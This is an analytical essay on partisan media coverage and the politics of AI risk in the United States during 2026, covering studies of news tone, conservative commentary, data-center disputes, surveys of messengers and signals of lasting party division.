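Tone needs a separate measure. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) describes a method that scores how favorably each outlet writes about each person it names. For each event, the method also subtracts an outlet's percentage of negative articles from its percentage of positive ones, so an outlet with 20% positive and 50% negative articles would score −30.

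The tone of an outlet's AI coverage means little unless it is compared with the tone of its other coverage. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared coverage from 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative, so these outlets covered AI less negatively than the rest of the news. North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely to convey a lesson about caution, but adjusting for the outlets' generally negative tone reduced that difference to 5 points.

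A comparison of Fox News with CNN would also need to account for who holds power. AllSides' *Media Bias Alert* compared how the two covered Biden's and Trump's executive orders on AI and found that each outlet's tone changed depending on who was in power. An outlet that criticizes AI policy under one president and praises it under the next may have no fixed view of AI.

### AI harms in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

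Liberal outlets were once more negative about AI than conservative ones. PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023) describes an analysis that counted positive and negative emotional words in 7,840 articles. Outlets such as The New York Times and The Guardian used a more negative tone than The Wall Street Journal and The Daily Mail. According to PsyPost, the articles date from May 2019 to May 2021. That was before ChatGPT was released and before most politicians had said anything about AI.

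A later study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used an AI model to sort the harms mentioned in 7,893 articles that 69 American outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. It took each outlet's political leaning from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Type of harm | Share of articles in left-leaning outlets | Share of articles in right-leaning outlets |
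|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets both worried about biased AI but disagreed about who its victims were. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives, for example by chatbots that had learned from Wikipedia. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of color and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

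Allaham and colleagues found no politicized language about the safety of AI systems themselves. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable systems, such as chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about AI that could cause extinction or escape human control. So until late 2024, readers of right-leaning outlets could encounter the argument for AI risk without any sign that it was a left-wing position.

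The right-leaning group contains only about 460 articles, and many paywalled articles are missing from the sample. The study also covers only articles that mention harm, so it can't show which side was more negative about AI overall. None of these studies counted which party's politicians the articles quoted.

### Commentators in the fall of 2026

Conservative commentators took up Trump's view of AI risk within days. On September 15, the day after Trump's "hoax" post, Will Cain's show discussed the claim (Fox News Radio, *Trump Says the Fear Over AI Is a Hoax. Is He Right?*, 2026). A day later, Brian Kilmeade's radio show discussed whether proposed guardrails were real safety measures or "a political push by Democrats ahead of the midterms" (Caterina, *AI Hysteria Causing A National Overreaction*, 2026).

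In *BROADCAST BIAS*, a Fox News opinion column published on September 18, Graham (2026) compared the warnings about AI risk to past "global warming panic". This comparison could be especially influential because the parties already disagree about climate change, so a conservative who has never thought about AI risk can apply a familiar opinion to it. Noel's history of commentators suggests that they can link issues in this way years before the parties divide.

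Conservative media also drew attention to who was giving the warnings. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, accused two of the three main broadcast networks of repeating "hysterical fears". Many conservatives distrust those networks, so they might treat a warning from them as an out-party cue even if no Democrat had spoken.

Critics of Fox noticed the same pattern. In *Fox News*, the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), which is hostile to the network, reviewed 20 hours of Fox programs from the week ending September 20 and concluded that the network was defending the AI industry. Tesfaye (2026), in *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI*, named Greg Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Cain as hosts pushing back against that anger as data centers became a midterm issue.

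Most of this coverage came too late to affect the mid-September poll in which many Republicans were unsure of Trump's priorities on AI. Some of them may have since learned his priorities from the coverage.

Cable viewers also hear a lot about the party they oppose. *Selling anger* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) found that Fox covered Democrats 60% of the time in 2024, and MSNBC did the reverse. If the same is true of AI coverage, Fox viewers will mostly hear what Democrats want to do about AI, and their reaction to Democrats may shape their opinion more than any Republican proposal does.

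### Conservative media and data centers

Right-wing commentators disagreed more about data centers. Berger's *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers* describes Fox programs that blamed foreign money for the protests, while other right-wing hosts accepted that much of the opposition was local. Kevin O'Leary, an investor planning a data center in Utah, suggested on Fox Business that China was funding his opponents. He later acknowledged having no evidence, and the anchor Maria Bartiromo apologized on air.

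Fox hosts also blamed the left for opposition to data centers. Berger's *Fox personalities blame “far-left activists” and China for driving data center opposition* quotes the Fox Business host Stuart Varney calling the opposition "an attack on American success". A Republican who disliked a data center planned nearby would hear from such coverage that this was a left-wing opinion.

Then a memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in Ohio, according to Newsweek's *Republicans turn on data centers after GOP warns of election risk*. In October, Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that also published Berger's articles, counted a 420% increase in favorable coverage of data centers on Fox News after the memo, to 5.2 times the earlier amount. Coverage of every kind may have grown as the election approached, so a fair test would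 also count unfavorable segments.

Democrats had their own reasons to make the issue partisan. In August, Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) reported on a memo in which Climate Power, a group that backs Democrats, advised the party's likely 2028 candidates to use falling support for data centers to talk about energy costs and the environment. If Merkley and Stecula are right, this strategy could help Democrats win votes but also make some Republicans less opposed to data centers. The local ballot results in November suggest that this shift among Republicans had not yet happened on a large scale.

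### Messengers from outside the parties

A warning could avoid this reaction if it came from someone not associated with either party, or from a politician who departs from their party's usual position. Toscano and Stone provide some evidence about what such people might say, from a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. The survey used a national sample and samples from six states, and participants read statements about AI by five public figures.

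| Source of the statement | Main point | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral judgment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and benefits a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | The US must remove red tape and build more infrastructure | 35% |
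| Marc Andreessen, investor | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Almost as many people disagreed with Andreessen (31%) as agreed with him. Far fewer disagreed with Altman (18%) or Sacks (21%).

Participants saw the statements without names, so the survey did not measure how much the speaker's identity matters. A call for moral judgment was popular, which is unsurprising, since supporting one requires no sacrifice and few people would argue for the opposite. To measure the pope's influence, researchers would have to show the same statement to some people with his name and to others without it.

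Naming the source of each message could change the order. Hawley's attack on a rich elite may appeal to Democrats until they learn that a conservative Republican wrote it. His name might help among Republicans, since Afrouzi and colleagues found that leaders are most persuasive when they surprise their own supporters. The pope belongs to no American party, but voters may judge him by what he has said about other political issues. Neutral experts such as Fauci persuaded both parties early in the pandemic, but people who warn about AI may find it harder to stay neutral once commentators describe them as part of a Democratic campaign.

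The same survey included an experiment that did mention party. Each participant heard that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held a certain position on AI. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, his voters were less willing to support a Republican who favored federal preemption, but in other states they were not. Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's predictions about their own votes too literally.

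The Institute for Family Studies had publicly warned against preemption before the survey, and its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* promotes the results as proof that rushing AI development is "a political loser for Republicans". The researchers say they tried to write neutral questions, and several participants complained that the survey favored the AI industry. But the institute chose which five statements to compare.

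### The charge that chatbots are "woke"

Most party cues about AI are about policy, but the charge that chatbots are "woke", or biased toward left-wing social views, links the technology itself to a party. Trump has often made this charge, and in July 2025 he signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Elon Musk has blamed the bias on the data companies use to train chatbots. Prominent Democrats have instead charged that AI repeats human prejudice against women and minorities.

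*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how such charges affect a chatbot's influence. Participants discussed a misconception with ChatGPT, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some read that its training data favored the other party. Others also read about Sam Altman's politics and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

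All the information about Altman was true. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help reelect Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticized the Democratic Party. So the researchers could make him look like an ally of either party by choosing which facts to mention, as a news editor could.

Without a warning, 34% of participants abandoned the misconception, compared with 22% of those given the stronger warning. The stronger warning reduced the chatbot's average influence by 28%, and the shorter one, which left out Altman, reduced it by 23%. A general statement that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect, so the reduction came from the suggestion that ChatGPT favored the other side.

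People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. This fits the loyalty explanation of party cues better than the shortcut explanation, since someone using the warning as a shortcut could have ignored what ChatGPT said. The warnings worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, although even without a warning, Republicans were more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

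The stronger warning also slightly reduced people's trust in chatbots and made them less willing to let politicians use AI to research policy. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not ask what rules people wanted for AI companies. Conservatives who believe chatbots lean left might want stricter rules for their makers, even if they agree with Trump that fears of extinction are a hoax.

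## Which signals would tie AI risk to one party for good

If Democrats and Republicans have divided over AI risk by the time Trump's term ends in January 2029, the division may fade after he leaves office. Or it may have reached *lock-in*, where a party division persists after the leader who began it leaves or changes position. The TikTok division was not locked in, because it shrank when Trump changed sides, but Republican doubts about COVID-19 vaccines persisted after he endorsed them.

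### What makes a position costly to reverse

When a party wants to change its position, people who joined or financed it because of the old position can make the change difficult. Ordinary voters are rarely the main obstacle, as Danish parties' reversals on welfare showed.

Activists have the most power over nominations, as Bawn and colleagues argue. A Republican who won a primary by promising to block AI rules could drop the promise later, but would risk facing a challenger who still believed in it. Activists are also slow to replace. A party that has spent ten years recruiting volunteers and convention delegates who hate a policy can't replace them before the next election.

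Donors can leave a party quickly, so their money keeps its position fixed only while they want the same policies. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, interviewed in *The political economy of AI* (Pethokoukis, 2025), thought the tech industry's attachment to the right was strong but might not last, because much of it grew out of frustration and backlash.

Recorded votes give opponents material for ads, as when a Democratic group attacked four House Republicans over the 2025 budget bill. A legislator who switches sides also gives former allies something to quote. Platform text is the weakest constraint because nobody can enforce it and parties normally write a new platform every four years. It is more useful as a record of which groups won the argument inside the party.

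### How often parties have changed sides

Nivola's *This Too Shall Pass* finds that abrupt reversals in party positions are uncommon and usually follow a great shock. His clearest example is the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which ended isolationism for most Republicans. Other reversals took much longer because a party's core supporters had to move too. Republicans were the more protectionist party from their founding in 1854 until about the middle of the twentieth century. The parties' difference on trade then faded, and it returned in the 1970s and 1980s with Democrats the more protectionist party. Trump has since led Republicans back toward tariffs, so a dominant leader can sometimes speed up a reversal.

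Nivola chose issues on which the parties had reversed themselves, so these cases can't show how often parties do so. A fair estimate would also have to include positions that never changed. But reversals are common enough that "for good" is too strong. Karol points out in *Party Position Change in American Politics* that many of the positions that now define the parties are fairly recent.

Karol views parties as coalitions of groups. On this view, a party should find a position easiest to abandon when none of its groups cares intensely about it, because nobody inside the party will fight for it. For years almost no group cared intensely about AI risk, but the donor networks of 2026 have begun to change that.

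Even a temporary party divide over AI risk could do lasting damage, because AI develops much faster than party coalitions change. If the parties took twenty years to agree again, they could be divided while most of the important decisions about AI were made.

### How much one cue could widen the gap

A simple calculation shows how quickly cues could divide voters. The numbers are illustrative. Take the partisan gap in support for a rule that would require safety tests of advanced AI:

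new gap = old gap + (*r*<sub>D</sub> × *s*<sub>D</sub>) + (*r*<sub>R</sub> × *s*<sub>R</sub>)

Here *r* is the share of a party's voters whom the cue reaches, and *s* is the average shift among those voters, in percentage points. A shift is positive if it widens the gap, which happens when Democrats become more supportive or Republicans become less supportive.

A party cue moved opinion by about 8 points on average in Robison's experiments. If the cue reaches half of each party and shifts those it reaches by 8 points in opposite directions, each party moves 0.5 × 8 = 4 points and the gap between them grows by 8. If only one party moves, the gap grows by 4.

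| What happens | Added by Democrats | Added by Republicans | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders take opposite sides and reach half of each party | 4 | 4 | 8 points |
| Only Republican voters move | 0 | 4 | 4 points |
| A Republican leader opposes the rule, and Democrats react by moving 4 points toward it | 2 | 4 | 6 points |
| Opposed leaders repeat themselves until they reach three-quarters of each party | 6 | 6 | 12 points |
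| Both parties' leaders support the rule | 4 | −4 | None |

Repetition widens the gap in this calculation only if it reaches new people. A leader who makes the same point every night to the same cable audience does not change *r*. Repetition can still keep the effect from fading. If nobody repeated the cue and half of the shift wore off within a month, the 8 points would shrink to 4.

Backlash could make a single leader as divisive as two opposing leaders. If Democrats recoiled from a Republican leader by the full 8 points, the gap would grow by 8 points even if no Democratic politician said anything. Experimental results differ on how common this reaction is, so a smaller backlash is a reasonable middle guess.

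The calculation measures how divided voters are, not how lasting the division is. A gap is locked in if it survives a leader changing sides, so a 10-point gap can be locked in when a 30-point gap is not.

### Six signals, in order of likely weight

No study has established how much of each signal it takes to make a partisan division permanent, so the ranking and thresholds below are judgments. They apply only to positions on severe harm from advanced AI. A party-line vote on electricity prices for data centers would not count.

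| Signal | What would cross the line | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed leaders | Both parties' most prominent leaders take opposite sides on the same binding rule and hold to them for a year | Not crossed; Trump's statements varied and Democrats had no common program |
| Party-line votes | In two successive Congresses, at least 90% of one party votes against at least 90% of the other on a bill mainly about AI risk | Not crossed |
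| Primary challenges | In one election year, three members of Congress from the same party lose primaries mainly for breaking with it on AI risk | Not crossed; both Alex Bores and the man who beat him favored AI safety |
| One-sided donor money | For two elections in a row, safety donors and industry donors each spend over 80% of their money helping one party, and not the same one | Not crossed; both main networks supported candidates in both parties |
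| Platform planks | The national platforms take opposite positions on binding rules for the most advanced AI | Next test in 2028 |
| One-party news coverage | For a year, at least three-quarters of the AI risk stories that mention politicians mention only those of one party, the same one each time | Unknown |

Party leaders taking opposing positions on AI risk is the first signal to watch for, because a clear split between them makes every other signal more likely. It is also the easiest signal to undo, since a leader can change position in one speech.

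A party-line vote on an AI bill would commit hundreds of politicians to a position at once. From January 2027, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor of each chamber. To pass a law, they will need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override his veto. They may prefer a bill that nearly every Republican opposes if they mainly want an issue for the 2028 election. Their choice of bill will therefore be an early sign of whether AI risk is becoming tied to one party.

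Primary defeats are rarer than votes but may be the best evidence of lock-in, because they show other politicians that disagreeing with the party on AI can end a career. The threshold is three defeats because a single defeat nearly always has several causes.

Donor money ranks lower because donors often follow politicians. Party platforms mostly record decisions that a party has already made. News coverage is last because reporters can't report a split between party leaders that doesn't exist. But once leaders have split, coverage largely determines *r*, the share of voters who find out.

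### Why data centers and jobs need separate treatment

The parties could divide permanently over data centers and still agree about catastrophic risk. In *The United States midterms come for AI*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes opposition to data centers from hostility to AI itself. The two overlap, but a person may have different reasons for each, such as fear of losing a job to AI and concern about a data center's effect on the local environment.

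In the 2025 interview, Leicht expected that a backlash over lost jobs might lead to limits on the commercial use of AI, while a backlash over misuse might lead to government oversight before a system's release or to legal liability. A party could therefore become known for protecting workers from AI without supporting any rule that would prevent a catastrophe.

The dispute over data centers can still spread to AI risk. If the same politicians attack data centers and warn about losing control of AI, voters may start to treat the two positions as belonging together. Pollsters could detect this by asking the same people about both. If Republicans who like data centers became much more likely than other Republicans to dismiss AI risk, that would show voters linking the two issues, even if the overall partisan gap on AI risk had barely changed.

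### If Democrats own caution

Democrats had a head start by the end of 2026. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and governors' races with ads about AI or holding tech companies accountable. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies ran only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. The group campaigns against the industry and compares races with ads, but the increase is too large for either fact to explain. The ads mostly linked tech companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption, though some candidates warned about the dangers of AI.

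Some donors want Democrats to own the issue, and others are trying to prevent it. According to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, the Public First network wants both parties to own AI safety, while Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance want to make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry. Gage credits those two groups with defeating all 11 of their general election targets, but warns that their influence is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats. The count of 11 includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so there were ten targets, nine of them Republicans.

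The same swing hurt Public First's attempt to build support in both parties. Gage lists candidates it backed, including four Democrats who won and four Republicans who lost. Senator Pete Ricketts was the exception among the Republicans. Support in Congress for caution about AI may therefore become more Democratic simply because Republicans who shared that view lost their races for other reasons.

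A disaster could tie AI risk to one party for good. Leicht argued in 2025 that if AI caused major job losses or some other visible harm, Democrats could easily blame the Trump administration's light regulation and close ties to the industry. He also thought that if Democrats went so far that they seemed to be persecuting tech companies, the industry's alliance with Republicans might become permanent.

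Winsor (2026), in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, wrote in September that neither party had claimed the fight over Big Tech and AI, and that Democratic leaders seemed reluctant to take it up. By late October, Mills and Curi saw the Democratic Party uniting around a more critical view of AI. Both accounts can be true, because likely presidential candidates can change position before the party's leaders in Congress do. But criticizing AI companies does not yet amount to taking a position on catastrophic risk.

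### If Republicans own caution

Republicans would be unlikely to make caution about AI their party's position while Trump led them, but a later shift is more plausible than it seems. According to Caltech's summary of research by Magistro and colleagues, American Democrats were generally optimistic about AI, even when it displaced workers, while Republicans were more skeptical when it threatened jobs. The researchers did not consider these differences entrenched, and polls from 2026 suggest that Democrats have since become the warier party.

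The Republican Party also has prominent critics of the industry. In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, Saunders places Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon on the party's anti-AI side. Some Democrats want to win the industry back. The Chamber of Progress, a center-left group with corporate partners, runs a project to restore Democrats' optimism about technology.

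If a Democrat with friends in the AI industry became president in 2029, Republicans would be free to attack the government's closeness to AI companies, much as Democrats do now. The partisan gap in trust in the government to regulate AI has already reversed once after a change of president. But to become the party of caution about catastrophic risk, Republicans would also have to answer Trump's argument, accepted by many of their voters, that regulation helps China.

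### If both parties stay split

Of the possible outcomes, a split within both parties is the closest to how things stood in December 2026. Saunders describes such a split. Among Democrats, he puts Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the anti-AI side and Reid Hoffman and Representative Ritchie Torres on the pro-AI side. Among Republicans, he puts Hawley on the anti-AI side and Vice President JD Vance and investors such as Marc Andreessen on the pro-AI side. His account covers politicians, donors and policy experts, and he says the effects on ordinary voters are slower and less clear.

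The categories are also rough. Saunders counts Bores among the pro-AI Democrats despite Bores's AI safety law. Someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still support strict rules to prevent catastrophe.

According to AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down*, Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York, both Democratic governors, signed AI oversight laws but stopped more aggressive measures under pressure from tech donors. Politicians in both parties have voiced concern about AI, including Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, a Republican.

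Critics in the two parties could form an alliance, but they agree more about who is at fault than about what to do. Saunders notes that Democratic critics have favored breaking up big tech companies or blocking their mergers, while Hawley has concentrated on their legal immunity for what users post and on banning TikTok. A split within a party can last a long time if its leaders avoid votes that would expose it. The 2028 presidential primaries will make such splits harder to hide, since candidates in both parties will probably have to take a side.

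### If safety stays a shared goal

Public opinion would make it easy for both parties to adopt AI safety as a goal and compete over who would do it better, as they do on corruption. In the September poll *Trump and AI*, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Later that month, Quinnipiac University found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI.

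Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early cooperation in state legislatures was "pseudo-consensus", in which lawmakers in both parties could support the same mild rule for different reasons. One example is a rule that job applicants be told when AI evaluates them. Republicans may have liked it because it cost businesses little and implicitly approved the technology's use, while Democrats may have seen it as a step toward tougher rules. The disagreement came out when someone proposed a tougher rule.

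Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan fight: how lawmakers define the problem, which policy tools they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy area they put the issue in. Lawmakers writing a bill on AI risk would have the best chance of avoiding such a fight if they defined the problem as a new technical danger, relied on academics whom both parties trusted, and avoided subjects the parties already fought over. Choosing the policy tools is the hardest part, because disclosure rules are easy to agree on but may not prevent a catastrophe. The power to block a dangerous system's release might prevent one, but it would give the parties much more to disagree about.

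### What analysts expect

Many analysts expect AI to divide the parties, though they give different reasons. Alexander thinks Republicans may oppose the new Democratic majorities' attempts to restrain AI, leading to "a more traditional party polarization". The Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) quotes Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who saw Republican doubts about regulation and Democratic concern about corporate power as continuing the parties' historical positions on technology. Dolan, reporting on the survey by Borwein and colleagues, also expects AI to become part of existing political debates, but cautions that opinions could shift as people gain experience with it.

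People who worry about AI safety have made some of the gloomiest forecasts. *AI Politics, Polarization and Chaos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI safety to pandemic safety just before COVID-19. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* argues that American issues become political almost by default, and that if one party completely opposed safety measures, there would be little hope of averting the dangers in the long run.

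That conclusion may be too pessimistic. A party that made AI safety its own issue could pass laws when it held power, which might achieve more than a vague goal that both parties endorsed and neither acted on. But the next majority can repeal such laws, as happened to the net neutrality rules. Some technologies, such as genetically modified food, never became partisan, which also counts against the claim about defaults.

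Others doubt that the division will follow party lines. Saunders thinks that if voters follow politicians, party leaders will decide the outcome, but if voters choose the party that fits what they already believe, their views on technology, jobs and regulation will decide it. Saunders favors the second account. But most voters had few settled beliefs about AI in 2026, and the research on sorting suggests that people adjust a new opinion to fit their party more readily than they change parties.

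*Artificial Debates*, a blog post about populism, predicts that some political force will build a professional movement around the demand to ban AI. It argues that a radical message is easier to communicate than a careful one, that many voters are already alarmed, and that nobody has explained to the public why AI is worth building. It does not say which party would adopt the cause, and such a movement could start in either.

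Leicht made a more recent forecast in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, recorded before the midterms. He said many politicians in both parties were still "hiding" because they didn't know which way opinion was moving or what to propose. He expected them to study polls after the election and conclude in 2027 that they had to act.

Those polls differ enough that politicians can believe whichever they prefer. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In Brent Buchanan's survey, only 1% named AI as what drove their vote. A candidate who believes the NBC figure will take a clear side early, while one who believes Buchanan's can keep waiting.

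Few of these forecasts include a date or a probability, so they will be hard to check. "AI will become politicized" would be true if Democrats became the more cautious party, if Republicans did, or if both parties were divided internally. Saunders is more careful than most, and calls his own predictions worth tracking but probably not worth betting on.
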